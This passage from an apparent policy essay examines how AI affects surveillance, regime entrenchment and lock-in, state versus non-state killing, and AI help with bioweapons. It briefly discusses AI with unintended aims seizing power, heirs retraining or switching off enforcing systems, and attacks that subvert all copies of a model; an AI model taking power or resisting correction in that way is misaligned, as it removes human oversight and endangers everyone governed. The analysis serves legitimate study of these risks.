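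More accurate software would not have spared most of these people. If a rule treats donations to a mosque as suspicious, a perfectly accurate system will find every donor. Officials chose the rule and built the camps, and the software mainly let them apply the rule to far more people than clerks could have checked. It also let a police officer treat an arrest as the computer's decision.

### What have language models added?

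Xu's data on prisoners end in 2017, and Beraja and colleagues' data on unrest end in 2020. At that time, a police force could not yet have used a language model to sort a million messages by their political content, so neither study can show what such models have done since.

The clearest change so far is in the rules for companies. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that since March 2022 China has required large platforms to register any recommendation system that could affect public opinion or mobilise people. Companies must assess these systems themselves and update the registration when a system changes. Similar rules now cover generative AI (software that produces text, images or speech) and also require identity checks for users, controls on content and human review of politically sensitive functions.

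Under such rules, the state therefore censors the chatbot itself. A user who asks it a political question has already given the company his identity, and the regulator holds the company responsible for the reply. The human review requirement suggests that officials do not trust the models to judge sensitive matters alone.

Censors also use AI. Carrozza and colleagues report that AI-powered filters remove posts from Chinese social media as people write them, but do not specify how much of this work language models do. In principle, a language model should be harder to fool than a keyword filter, because it can often work out what a new slang term means from context. It could also summarise a suspect's messages for an officer who has no time to read them. Earlier research has shown that language models can help identify anonymous authors.

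Evasion can also work without words. In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a model to analyze.

Some of the same controls may reach people outside China. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that many freely available models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, come from Chinese companies and are hard for outsiders to check for hidden restrictions. Dissidents who use an American company's model instead may have to send their data to its servers and can lose access without warning. A small group using AI to translate witness statements has to accept one of these risks.

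### Surveillance in democracies

Democratic governments use many of the same tools for a mixture of purposes, and a single system can be used for ordinary police work, contested surveillance and repression. Police who use a camera to find a stolen car, under a law that courts enforce, are doing ordinary police work. Surveillance becomes contested when the law is unclear or nobody checks how officers use it. It becomes repression when a government uses it against its opponents.

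Number-plate cameras from the American company Flock Safety show how the first can turn into the second. They operate in over 6,000 US cities, and the company's customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as the police. Officers have to record why they search the data, but Sania and colleagues report that investigators found entries too vague to check. Informal sharing also lets federal agencies get around state laws that limit access, and Flock cannot detect abuse by its own users. None of this shows that the government used the cameras to silence opponents, but such use would be hard to discover.

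In Britain, 13 police forces have used vans with live facial recognition to look for suspects. No dedicated law governs this, only a patchwork of recommendations, and officers have wide discretion over when to use the vans. Outside researchers have at least evaluated the vans, and the results are public.

Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud. It wrongly flagged applications from people without Dutch citizenship more often than those from citizens, and the city abandoned it after a series of audits. The system treated claimants unfairly, but it was not an attempt to suppress opposition.

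Moscow's facial-recognition system, Sfera, began as a way for passengers to pay for the metro. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some residents who had protested before reported being arrested ahead of major holidays, when they had no demonstration planned. A 2022 Russian law limits the use of biometric data but exempts law enforcement and the security services. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of Nikolay Glukhin in 2023, after the metro's cameras had identified him following a one-man protest, but by then Russia no longer accepted the court's authority.

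Sania and colleagues conclude that a country's political system does not fully explain which surveillance systems have features that help repression. This is true of the six systems they studied, but it doesn't mean that democracies and dictatorships use surveillance in similar ways. They looked for features that make abuse easier and left features that prevent it for later research. Amsterdam's was the only one of the six that officials are known to have formally dismantled, while the American and British systems were still expanding.

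Even a government with good intentions leaves its cameras and databases to the next one. Carrozza and colleagues think a facial-recognition network linked to a national identity database is hard to remove, whoever is in power. Moscow first offered facial recognition to passengers as a quicker way through the ticket gates.

### How much do errors and evasion limit AI?

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can reliably pick dissidents out of a whole population. They imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the government. If it is 99 per cent accurate, it will catch most of the ten but also flag about 1 per cent of everyone else. The table shows how the result changes with accuracy.

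| Accuracy | Real threats flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

Police who investigate every flag waste most of their time and make enemies of people who have done nothing, but if they raise the threshold, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that more computing power cannot remove this problem. Their claim seems too strong, since cutting the error rate tenfold also cuts false alarms tenfold. But such accuracy would be very hard to reach, because a government has few reliable examples to train on. People who fear the state hide their views, so the government doesn't know which of a million apparently loyal citizens are actually loyal.

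False alarms also protect citizens only if the government minds them. A list with 10,000 wrong names is a serious problem for a regime that wants to arrest ten organisers without disturbing anyone else, but a regime that wants to frighten a minority may not regard those names as wrong. Police in Xinjiang detained people on statistically indefensible criteria, and the system still worked as an instrument of mass detention.

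Errors may still hurt a government in the long run, because people have less reason to obey if the software flags them no matter how they behave.

Local officials can also misuse a system for their own purposes. During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people a green, yellow or red code on their phones, and a red code could confine them to their homes. In 2022, when customers of rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to protest over their frozen savings, officials reportedly turned their codes red. This kept protesters away, but it also showed the public that officials could use a health measure as a political tool.

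The same officials supply much of the information that reaches Beijing. They have reason to leave incidents out if their promotion depends on stability, and to exaggerate threats if their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software may also overstate how well it works. An automated score built on such reports can look more objective than the reports themselves, and leaders may trust it more than they should.

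Ordinary people also evade or defy surveillance. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, and Chinese internet users invent slang and move to private chats. In Iran, women kept appearing in public without headscarves after the government installed AI cameras to detect them.

Surveillance has not ended protest in China. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in incidents, many of them over unpaid wages, seized land or pollution. Protests against pandemic restrictions spread for months in 2022 before the government gave way. The rise in incidents is consistent with the finding that facial recognition reduces unrest. Grievances may have grown faster than the police's ability to contain them, and there might have been even more protests without the cameras. Researchers may also have become better at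 finding incidents.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from treating all surveillance alike. The conference paper *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026) distinguishes visible cameras, which make people more careful, from software that identifies individuals so that officials can intervene. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more compliant at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it. Fear of being watched may wear off in this way, but that does not protect an organiser whom the police have already found.

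AI has so far added to older methods of repression more than it has replaced them, and people still do much of the work. China relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and informers, many of whom were in place long before the software. They can knock on a door, talk to a suspect's family or notice that someone has new visitors.

### Has AI helped a state to kill its own people?

None of the studies described here links AI to a state's mass killing of its own population. The closest is about internet access in Syria's civil war, where the government did not need AI.

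*Repression Technology* (Gohdes, 2020) compares killings by government forces with how much internet access each area had. Where access was better, a larger share of the killings targeted particular victims, and the government killed more indiscriminately where it limited access. The only AI in the study is the machine learning Gohdes used to sort written records of the deaths into targeted and indiscriminate killings.

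Her explanation is that people who go online reveal who they are and whom they know. According to Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*, Syria's government had a history of spying on telephone calls and extended this to social media. A shutdown makes it harder for rebels to organise, but it also cuts off the information the security services need to find them.

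Even where the internet was fully accessible and the government had good information, only about one in four killings was targeted, according to early results from Gohdes (2014).

The link between shutdowns and indiscriminate killing may not be simply causal. According to a CPH Tech Policy Brief on Gohdes's later book, the government timed large shutdowns to coincide with military offensives. Generals who had decided to shell a town may have cut its internet as part of the same plan. Witnesses in a blackout may also have been unable to report details, which would make some targeted killings look indiscriminate.

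AI has had a more direct part in killing abroad. Israel's military identified suspected militants in Gaza with a system called Lavender, which had an error rate of about 10 per cent. Some of its criteria, such as changing phones or addresses often, also fit people fleeing a war. The military says that analysts checked each target against international law and its own rules. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that analysts sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target, enough to confirm that the person was male. The case suggests that human approval can become a formality once software supplies names faster than people can check them, although Israel used the system in a war and Gaza's residents are not its citizens.

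Iran's massacre in January 2026 shows how little technology a government needs to put down protests. The government's cameras had not kept millions of people off the streets, and Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and militias rather than to technological control. The blackout of 8 January also resembles the Syrian pattern, since it cut off much of what the government could have learned from people's phones just as its forces began firing into crowds.

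## Could AI make a repressive regime permanent?

Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026, but it may still fall to later protests or a quarrel among its generals. AI could make either outcome less likely without ruling it out. Entrenchment means a regime's growing ability to avoid removal by election, revolt, coup or outside force. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which a regime or its aims could last indefinitely. It is much harder to achieve, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

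### How long have dictatorships lasted?

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) lists 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some point between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by its rules, written or not, about who belongs to the group that picks leaders and makes policy. A regime can therefore outlive its leader. Iran's monarchy, for example, counts as one regime under two shahs. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime.

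The 280 regimes ruled for a total of 4,587 years in the data, or about 16 years each. Their full lifetimes were longer on average, because some began before 1946 and others were still in power in 2010. If all 280 had fallen, the yearly risk of falling would have been 280 ÷ 4,587, or about 6 per cent. Some survived, so the true figure must be lower. The table starts from 6 per cent and assumes, unrealistically, that the risk stays the same every year.

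| Chance of falling each year | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 years | 5% | Practically none |
| 3% | 33 years | 22% | Practically none |
| 0.6% | 167 years | 74% | 0.2% |
| 0.07% | 1,400 years | 97% | 50% |

A regime that cut its risk of falling tenfold would outlive everyone now under its rule, but it would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to cut the risk more than eightyfold. People living under the regime have good reason to fear the outcome in the third row as much as the one in the fourth.

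These figures depend on what counts as the end of a regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016 and uses a lower threshold. For example, it treats the 1953 coup in Iran as the start of a new regime, although the shah kept his throne. Where the two datasets overlap, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods. Neither dataset is recent enough to show how today's AI has affected regime survival, so they provide only a baseline.

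Citizens also often remain unfree after a regime ends. According to Geddes and colleagues, more than half of autocratic breakdowns led to another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. A new autocracy would probably keep the old one's cameras and files. AI could therefore help repression persist in a country for a century, even if no single regime lasted fifty years.

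### Death and succession

A dictator's death can change a regime even when nobody rebels. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was the main weakness of the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century. His chapter "The totalitarian threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), is about regimes that try to remake how people think and behave. He considers ordinary dictatorships, whose rulers mostly want obedience, quite durable already.

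Caplan argues that communist rule was most secure when it performed worst. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, although millions starved under them. Change came from their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping privatised Chinese farming in all but name, and Mikhail Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he could not contain. Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have prevented the collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job. His account fits with what Djuve and colleagues found, that regimes since 1789 have most often ended through coups or changes guided by the rulers themselves.

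If Caplan is right, better surveillance of the public does little to prolong a regime, because a government can keep a country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater danger to the regime is an official who hides his doubts until he reaches the top. Caplan imagined that brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify such people. A language model might do so more cheaply by reading thirty years of an official's messages, although ambitious officials would soon learn to sound loyal in writing.

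AI could also prolong a dictator's rule by extending his life. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, perhaps greatly extending healthy life, so a middle-aged dictator might live to benefit. But Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons before they grow old. Longer lives would matter more if AI had already removed those other threats to their rule.

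A regime can prepare for succession even without new technology. Absolute monarchs seem safer where the eldest son inherits automatically, probably because courtiers know who will rule next and can wait for him. The Islamic Republic also survived Khamenei's sudden death.

### Coups, revolts and elections

A ruler who used AI to replace or watch his officers would be harder to overthrow. But as long as control of the AI can pass from one person to another, a coup remains possible, and it may become more attractive because the winner takes over an obedient army.

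Even if AI prevented every revolt, a regime might be only slightly safer. Revolts made up about a tenth of the risk to the leaders in Svolik's data. If the same were true for regimes, preventing every revolt would lower a 6 per cent yearly risk of losing power to 5.4 per cent. The actual effect would be somewhat larger, since protests also encourage coups and resignations.

Elections end repressive regimes mainly when rulers misjudge how people will vote. In 1988 Chile's military ruler, Augusto Pinochet, held a referendum on whether he should stay in office, and lost. With AI that measured public opinion accurately, he could have foreseen the loss and decided not to hold the vote, or identified which voters to bribe or frighten. Elections would still threaten rulers who needed them for legitimacy and could not trust AI's forecasts.

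### Economic failure

Djuve and colleagues found that low incomes and slow growth make regimes more likely to fall. Low incomes are also strongly linked to popular uprisings. Geddes and colleagues explain that some earlier research missed cases in which an economic crisis led to one dictator replacing another, because it counted only falls that led to democracy. That research therefore suggested that crises do not destabilise dictatorships.

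This seems to conflict with Caplan's claim that communist rule was safest during its famines. But hunger probably endangers a government only if hungry people can organise or officials lose confidence in it, and Stalin and Mao had largely prevented both.

AI could help a regime survive economic failure by making the country richer or by making the government less dependent on its citizens' work. But the gains might go mostly to countries that design the chips and own the best models. A government that relied on imported hardware for its income could run short of money if a supplier stopped selling, and would then have to ask more of its citizens than they were used to giving.

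### Could AI preserve a ruler's aims after his death?

A regime could reduce all these risks and still drift away from its founder's intentions. *AGI and Lock-in* is about preventing that drift. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. No system meets that definition yet. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make extremely stable institutions feasible, but they make no firm claim about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

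One argument that AI could make a repressive regime permanent starts with the possibility of preserving a ruler's judgment. A written constitution cannot settle questions its drafters never thought of, so later readers have to guess. An AI system could instead spend years learning how a ruler judges difficult cases, and people could consult an unchanged copy of it long after he died. If scientists learned to emulate a human brain on a computer, people might even be able to consult a copy of the ruler's own mind.

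Digital copies can also avoid the errors that creep in when one generation teaches the next. Suppose that each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting an item wrong, and that the institution follows the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent. With five copies it falls to about 0.001 per cent. Copies in many different places would also survive an earthquake or a fire in any one of them.

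Error correction keeps the stored data intact, but it cannot guarantee that an AI system will keep applying the data in the same way. The system has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might alter its aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting systems to a tested state, having less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones, and putting important decisions to several fresh copies that hear the arguments in different orders. An institution that still feared a change in its systems' aims could forbid the research or philosophy that might cause it. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this part of the argument than of the part about storage.

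The argument also assumes that developers can make AI reliably pursue the aims they choose, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues think a dictatorship would face an easier version of this problem than today's companies do, because it could use slow and expensive methods and ban any rival system. If it failed to solve the problem, they expect AI with unintended aims to take power. That would also be a disaster, but it would not preserve the ruler's aims.

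The assumption about rivals matters most here. Finnveden and colleagues project a lifespan of millions of years only for an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, such as one set up jointly by most of the world's powers. Such an institution could afford to have a loyal AI system watch every person if computing prices fell far enough. At the 2022 prices they cite, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched, which no government could pay for a whole population. If prices fell a hundredfold, the annual cost per person would be under $900. They doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to found a rival.

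A national government in a divided world has no such dominance, so it can still lose a war to a neighbour even if it stores its founder's aims faithfully.

### How stable deterrence protects regimes

Germany's defeat in 1945 ended Hitler's rule after twelve years, and Caplan thinks nothing inside the country would have removed him. Deterrence stable enough to prevent such wars would also prevent regimes from ending this way. If MAIM worked, neither the United States nor China could use force to free the other's citizens from a repressive government.

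Foreign intervention removed only about one in twenty of the leaders in Svolik's data, so ending it altogether would have a small direct effect, reducing a 6 per cent yearly risk of removal to about 5.7 per cent. Conquest also does not reliably free people. Geddes and colleagues found preliminary evidence that dictatorships forced from power are less likely to become democracies.

The indirect effect may be larger, because fear of foreign defeat limits what a regime can safely do at home. Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. If they let officials travel and trade, the officials see that people in freer countries are richer and happier, and may lose faith in the system. If rulers cut the country off, it stops learning from others and eventually falls so far behind that a foreign power can remove them at little risk.

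Stable deterrence lets rulers escape the second half of this dilemma. North Korea is poor and isolated, but its nuclear weapons protect it even if it falls behind. MAIM would protect a closed country less, because a government has to keep up in espionage and hacking to sabotage its rivals' AI projects.

AI might make a standoff permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that governments with conflicting aims could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, and give those systems the military power to enforce it. The promises that Delaney doubted could then become binding. But if the compromise guaranteed both regimes' survival, the AI systems enforcing the peace would also keep both governments in power.

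### Would competition with freer states still weaken them?

Defenders of deterrence can reply that rivals can bring down a regime without invading it. The Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads and nobody was attacking it. Caplan attributes this largely to comparison with the West, which senior officials were especially likely to have seen for themselves. Deterrence did not stop people in the Soviet Union from learning how Americans lived.

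Deterrence may also prevent the worst form of lock-in, a lasting totalitarian world government, by keeping countries independent. Caplan guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that such a government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He would lower the figure to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. Under a totalitarian world government, people would have no freer country to compare their own with, and the government could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival.

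Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought this implausible because modern communications would let other countries catch up first. Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility much more seriously, and MAIM is meant partly to prevent it.

The reply depends on some of the surviving countries being free. Caplan also considers the world of George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states fight one another forever. None makes the others look bad by comparison, and each uses its enemies to keep its own people loyal. MAIM would not create this world by itself, because it would leave many other countries in existence, but it would come closer to doing so if the democracies became repressive too.

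Comparison with freer countries also does less to weaken a government that makes its people reasonably prosperous. China has let its citizens trade, study and travel abroad for decades, and the Communist Party remains in power. Caplan argues that merely authoritarian governments can give people decent lives, so contact with the outside world does little to demoralise them. AI could extend this advantage to harsher regimes by raising living standards. It could also make isolation less damaging, since AI systems doing research in a closed country would need neither foreign colleagues nor permission to attend conferences, though for now they would probably need foreign chips.

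The reply therefore answers the claim that stable deterrence makes regimes permanent, but it is weaker against the claim that deterrence helps them last. Communist rule in Russia continued for more than seventy years, and any relief that competition with the West brought came too late for most of the people who lived under it.

### Could a ruler keep control of the AI?

Other dictators' subordinates, like Saddam's, were afraid to bring them bad news. Caplan gives the examples of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler, who ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. An AI adviser could in principle be more honest because it has no family to protect, but its developers may train it to avoid answers that would get them arrested. Bad information makes disasters more likely, but it doesn't always threaten the ruler's hold on power.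 Mao, for example, remained in power through a famine that killed 30 million people.

It is also unclear who would command the AI. A party, an army and a secret police may serve the same ruler but have different aims, and each would want the system to obey its own chief. The problem gets worse after the ruler dies, because his heirs would have good reason to retrain a system that still enforced his wishes, or to switch it off.

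A ruler could prevent this only by giving up his own power to change the system. Somebody will inherit any off switch he keeps, but without one he can't correct mistakes in the design. Rulers who have spent their careers making sure nobody can overrule them may find this hard to accept, though some might do so near the end of their lives, when they have less to lose.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that governments will stay in control of AI. He argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that legal rules cannot reach, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democracies. But his argument is mainly about whether law can hold such systems to account, and a dictator who never relied on law can still cut the electricity to a data centre. Even if Veitch is right, citizens might gain nothing from their government's loss of control, because the surveillance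 could continue with nobody to appeal to.

The calculation for three and five copies assumes that each copy fails independently, but copies of one model share the same flaws. If a hacker finds an input that makes one copy misbehave, the same input will probably work on all of them, and a majority vote would offer no protection. A government that runs its police, army and censorship on one system could lose all three within hours. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could resist attack, since centralised power might be exposed to attacks that a more divided world would survive.

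### Forecasts over centuries

Caplan admits that his 5 per cent involves guesswork and defends it as a way of making disagreements clear. That is reasonable, but nobody can test a forecast about the next two thousand years, and his figures depend on judgements about technologies that did not exist when he wrote. The historical record is not much help either, because Djuve and colleagues found that regime breakdowns came in waves. Breakdowns were frequent from the First World War until a few years after the Cold War, and a forecast based on a quiet period would have been badly wrong about the period that followed.

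As Finnveden and colleagues point out, a government that wants to stay in power could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to develop better methods and extend its expected life to a few centuries. Lock-in could therefore happen without anyone planning it, through a series of rulers who each wanted only to stay in power until they died.

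## Is the danger from states greater than the danger from non-state actors?

A ruler who wants only to stay in power may kill a great many people to do it. In its strong form, the objection is that this danger is at least as great as the danger from terrorists. The historical record is the obvious place to start, although almost all of it comes from a time when neither side had much AI.

### The twentieth century

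In the best-known count, *Death by Government*, the American political scientist R. J. Rummel (1994) estimated that democide killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. He used the term for the intentional killing of any number of unarmed people by agents of a government. It includes prisoners worked to death, peasants starved on purpose and civilians bombed indiscriminately. Rummel counted soldiers who died in battle separately, at about 34 million.

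| Who did the killing, 1900–1987 | Own population | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 0.16 million | 1.9 million |
| Authoritarian governments | 26.1 million | 2.6 million |
| Totalitarian governments | 103.2 million | 34.8 million |
| Groups with no identifiable regime, such as international terrorists and guerrillas | 0.46 million | 0.05 million |

On these figures, governments killed more than three times as many of their own people as they did foreigners. They also killed about 250 times as many of their own people as the groups in the last row killed in total.

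We would expect something like this if the objection were right, but simpler explanations could also account for it. A government always has its own people within reach, whereas it can usually kill foreigners in large numbers only during a war. Much of the killing also happened before any state had nuclear weapons, so it is poor evidence about deterrence between nuclear powers.

Democracies show the opposite pattern, having killed about twelve foreigners for every citizen. Most of the foreigners died in wars, many in the bombing of German and Japanese cities. Elections and courts seem to have protected voters much better than people who could not vote.

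### The dispute over Rummel's figures

Barbara Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, criticized Rummel's book in a 1996 review and later assessed it more sympathetically. Her main complaint about the data was that he nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. She also thought democide was too broad a concept to explain well, because it combines genocide with many other kinds of killing. But she defended him against country specialists who wanted more precision than anyone can achieve, since few killers keep honest records and Rummel did report ranges.

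The death toll is uncertain even in a well-known case like Cambodia. Harff at first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million people killed during the four years of Khmer Rouge rule, then lowered hers after reading a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. Rummel's estimate for the same period is 2 million.

In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) found that Rummel's estimate for communist Yugoslavia relied largely on hearsay and on claims by highly biased writers. Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. Dulić argues that they do not when the high and low estimates lie far apart, because a few wild claims can pull the middle figure upwards. Yugoslavia makes up less than 1 per cent of Rummel's total, so correcting it would change little, but Dulić's concern is that Rummel may have used similar sources elsewhere. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić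 complained that Rummel had avoided this point.

Rummel later raised his total for the whole century to 262 million. According to the web page *20th Century Democide*, he added 38 million for the famine of 1958–62 under Mao, which he had previously left out, and 50 million for deaths under colonial rule. These two decisions about what to count added 88 million deaths, more than half of his original figure. Better population statistics could not settle whether Mao intended the famine, because that is a question about motive.

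Even with these caveats, governments have killed more people than non-state actors have. If Rummel had overstated domestic killing fivefold, governments would still have killed about 26 million of their own people. The lower estimate for Cambodia alone is more than twice his total for groups with no identifiable regime.

But that total is low partly because Rummel counted rebels and warlords who controlled territory as de facto governments. Mao's figure includes his years as a guerrilla leader, and the figure for Chiang Kai-shek, who later ruled China, includes his years as a warlord. Rummel's table therefore includes some of the most powerful rebels in the government total rather than the non-state one.

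Harff also disagreed with Rummel's slogan that power kills and absolute power kills absolutely. She thinks a regime's power permits mass killing but does not by itself cause it. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy when its military squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel party in 1989–90. If Harff is right, even if AI made mass killing easier for many governments, most of them would still not do it. The danger would be concentrated in governments that face a serious revolt or hold an ideology that treats some group as an enemy.

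### Killing since 1989

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, uses a narrower measure called one-sided violence, which counts attacks on civilians by governments and formally organised armed groups if they cause at least 25 deaths. The measure excludes civilians caught in crossfire and does not clearly cover people who starve in labour camps.

Between 1989 and 2014 non-state groups killed an average of 6,598 civilians a year in this way, on the programme's best estimates, or about 172,000 in all. One genocide probably outweighs them. In Rwanda in 1994, according to UCDP, government troops and paramilitaries systematically killed Tutsi and moderate Hutu for a hundred days. The Polynational War Memorial, a website that compiles war deaths, gives the programme's low and high figures for one-sided killing by Rwandan forces and militias as 176,040 and 806,830.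 Even the low figure slightly exceeds the worldwide non-state total for 26 years. (The comparison is rough, because the Rwandan range also covers rebels and militias, some of whose victims may belong in the other total.)

In 2025 the order was reversed, and non-state groups killed more civilians than governments did. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), one-sided violence killed about 76,500 people that year, the most since 1994, mainly because a paramilitary alliance massacred civilians after conquering the city of El Fasher in Sudan. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) analysed the same data for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, and a summary of it in Transcend Media Service's *Conflict Trends* (2026) attributes almost 5,900 of the deaths, about 8 per cent, to governments. A notable number of these people died in violence after Tanzania's election, which OPB's *Conflicts are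 on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) describes as a government crackdown on protests. The government figure for 2026 may well be higher, since Iran's security forces killed several thousand people in January alone.

The alliance that took El Fasher counts as a non-state actor in these data, but it has little in common with Aum Shinrikyo. An army that can conquer a city has commanders, territory and supply lines, so states can threaten it, and Rummel would probably have counted it as a de facto government. The argument for keeping AI from non-state actors is mostly about small groups that nobody can find or threaten.

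Terrorist groups have killed far fewer people than governments have. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. UCDP's non-state totals combine bombings by small groups with massacres by rebel armies and leave out people who act alone, so they do not measure terrorism separately. But they include the killings of every organised terrorist group above UCDP's threshold, so those groups can have killed only a fraction as many people as governments have.

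### Why past terrorism may be a poor guide

Safety advocates can accept this record and still think that terrorists with advanced AI would be the greater danger. They argue that terrorists killed so few people because they lacked skill, which AI may give them.

Aum Shinrikyo is the best example for the view that non-state actors are the greater danger. *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes how the well-funded cult tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax before it turned to nerve gas. Its members could not tell natural strains of the botulinum bacterium apart. They grew anthrax from vaccine samples, hoping it would be lethal, but it was not. The sarin they released in Tokyo was too contaminated with other chemicals to kill on a large scale. An AI system with expert knowledge might have warned them about each mistake.

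The essay's claim that such help would have made the weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal" is doubtful for sarin, since even pure nerve gas kills only the people it reaches. The claim is more plausible for a virus that spreads from person to person. Such a virus needs no large organisation to distribute it, so a few people could cause deaths in many countries. Covid killed around 30 million people, and a virus deliberately made to spread easily and kill a larger share of the people it infects might kill hundreds of millions.

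The reply also depends on how many people have the capability. If n people could each carry out an attack, and each has an independent yearly chance p of doing so, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person capable of an attack has a one in 100,000 chance of carrying one out in a given year. With 100 such people, the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.1 per cent. With 100,000, it is about 63 per cent, even though each person is no more dangerous than before. This is why advocates say that a single failure among many people with this capability is enough. By contrast, a government that refuses to repress its people protects them even if another government represses its own.

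People are not all equally likely to attack, and most who gain the ability will not want to use it. A commenter on a related essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, takes this objection further. The security expert Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage cheaply. It produced plenty, yet terrorists rarely try anything of the kind, so the commenter concludes that a lack of knowledge cannot be the only thing holding them back. The author agrees that potential bioterrorists are few, but replies that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce the small probabilities that matter here. He also fears that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings seem to have done in the United States.

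The calculation about many holders also applies to governments. *AI and Cheap Weapons* discusses mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists who were once interested in making them now recommend that nobody try. The essay suggests that a rogue government might build them anyway as a last-resort deterrent, particularly if it could not obtain nuclear weapons. Restricting dangerous biology to states is therefore safer than publishing it, but less safe than having nobody do it. Michael O'Hanlon, in the Brookings collection, points out that states have struggled to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons, because a laboratory lacks the large, distinctive footprint of a nuclear plant.

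### How much does AI help with biological weapons?

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of difficult questions about practical work with viruses. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* reports that by mid-2025 several widely available models outperformed expert virologists on it. More recently, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent, higher than the human experts who had taken the test.

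When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company can fail to rule out a risk simply because its tests are not good enough.

A randomised trial by Hong and co-authors (February 2026) had novices do laboratory work with or without help from AI, which is a closer test of whether they could grow a virus than having an AI answer questions. There were some signs that the AI helped with particular tasks, but it had no significant effect on how many people succeeded across the three core tasks together. This is the best evidence that AI systems, despite their strong test scores, had not yet turned beginners into capable virologists.

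The trial may understate the danger from AI. It used models from mid-2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since. The lack of a statistically significant result does not rule out a real effect. In a hypothetical trial where 5 out of 100 people succeeded without AI and 10 out of 100 with it, chance alone could easily explain the difference, but a doubling would matter if it applied to everyone with access. The trial also tested beginners, while the more worrying user may be someone with some training who gets stuck at one step. However, the trial may overstate the danger in another respect, because it did not test whether an attacker could obtain a dangerous starting material, spread it effectively and avoid arrest.

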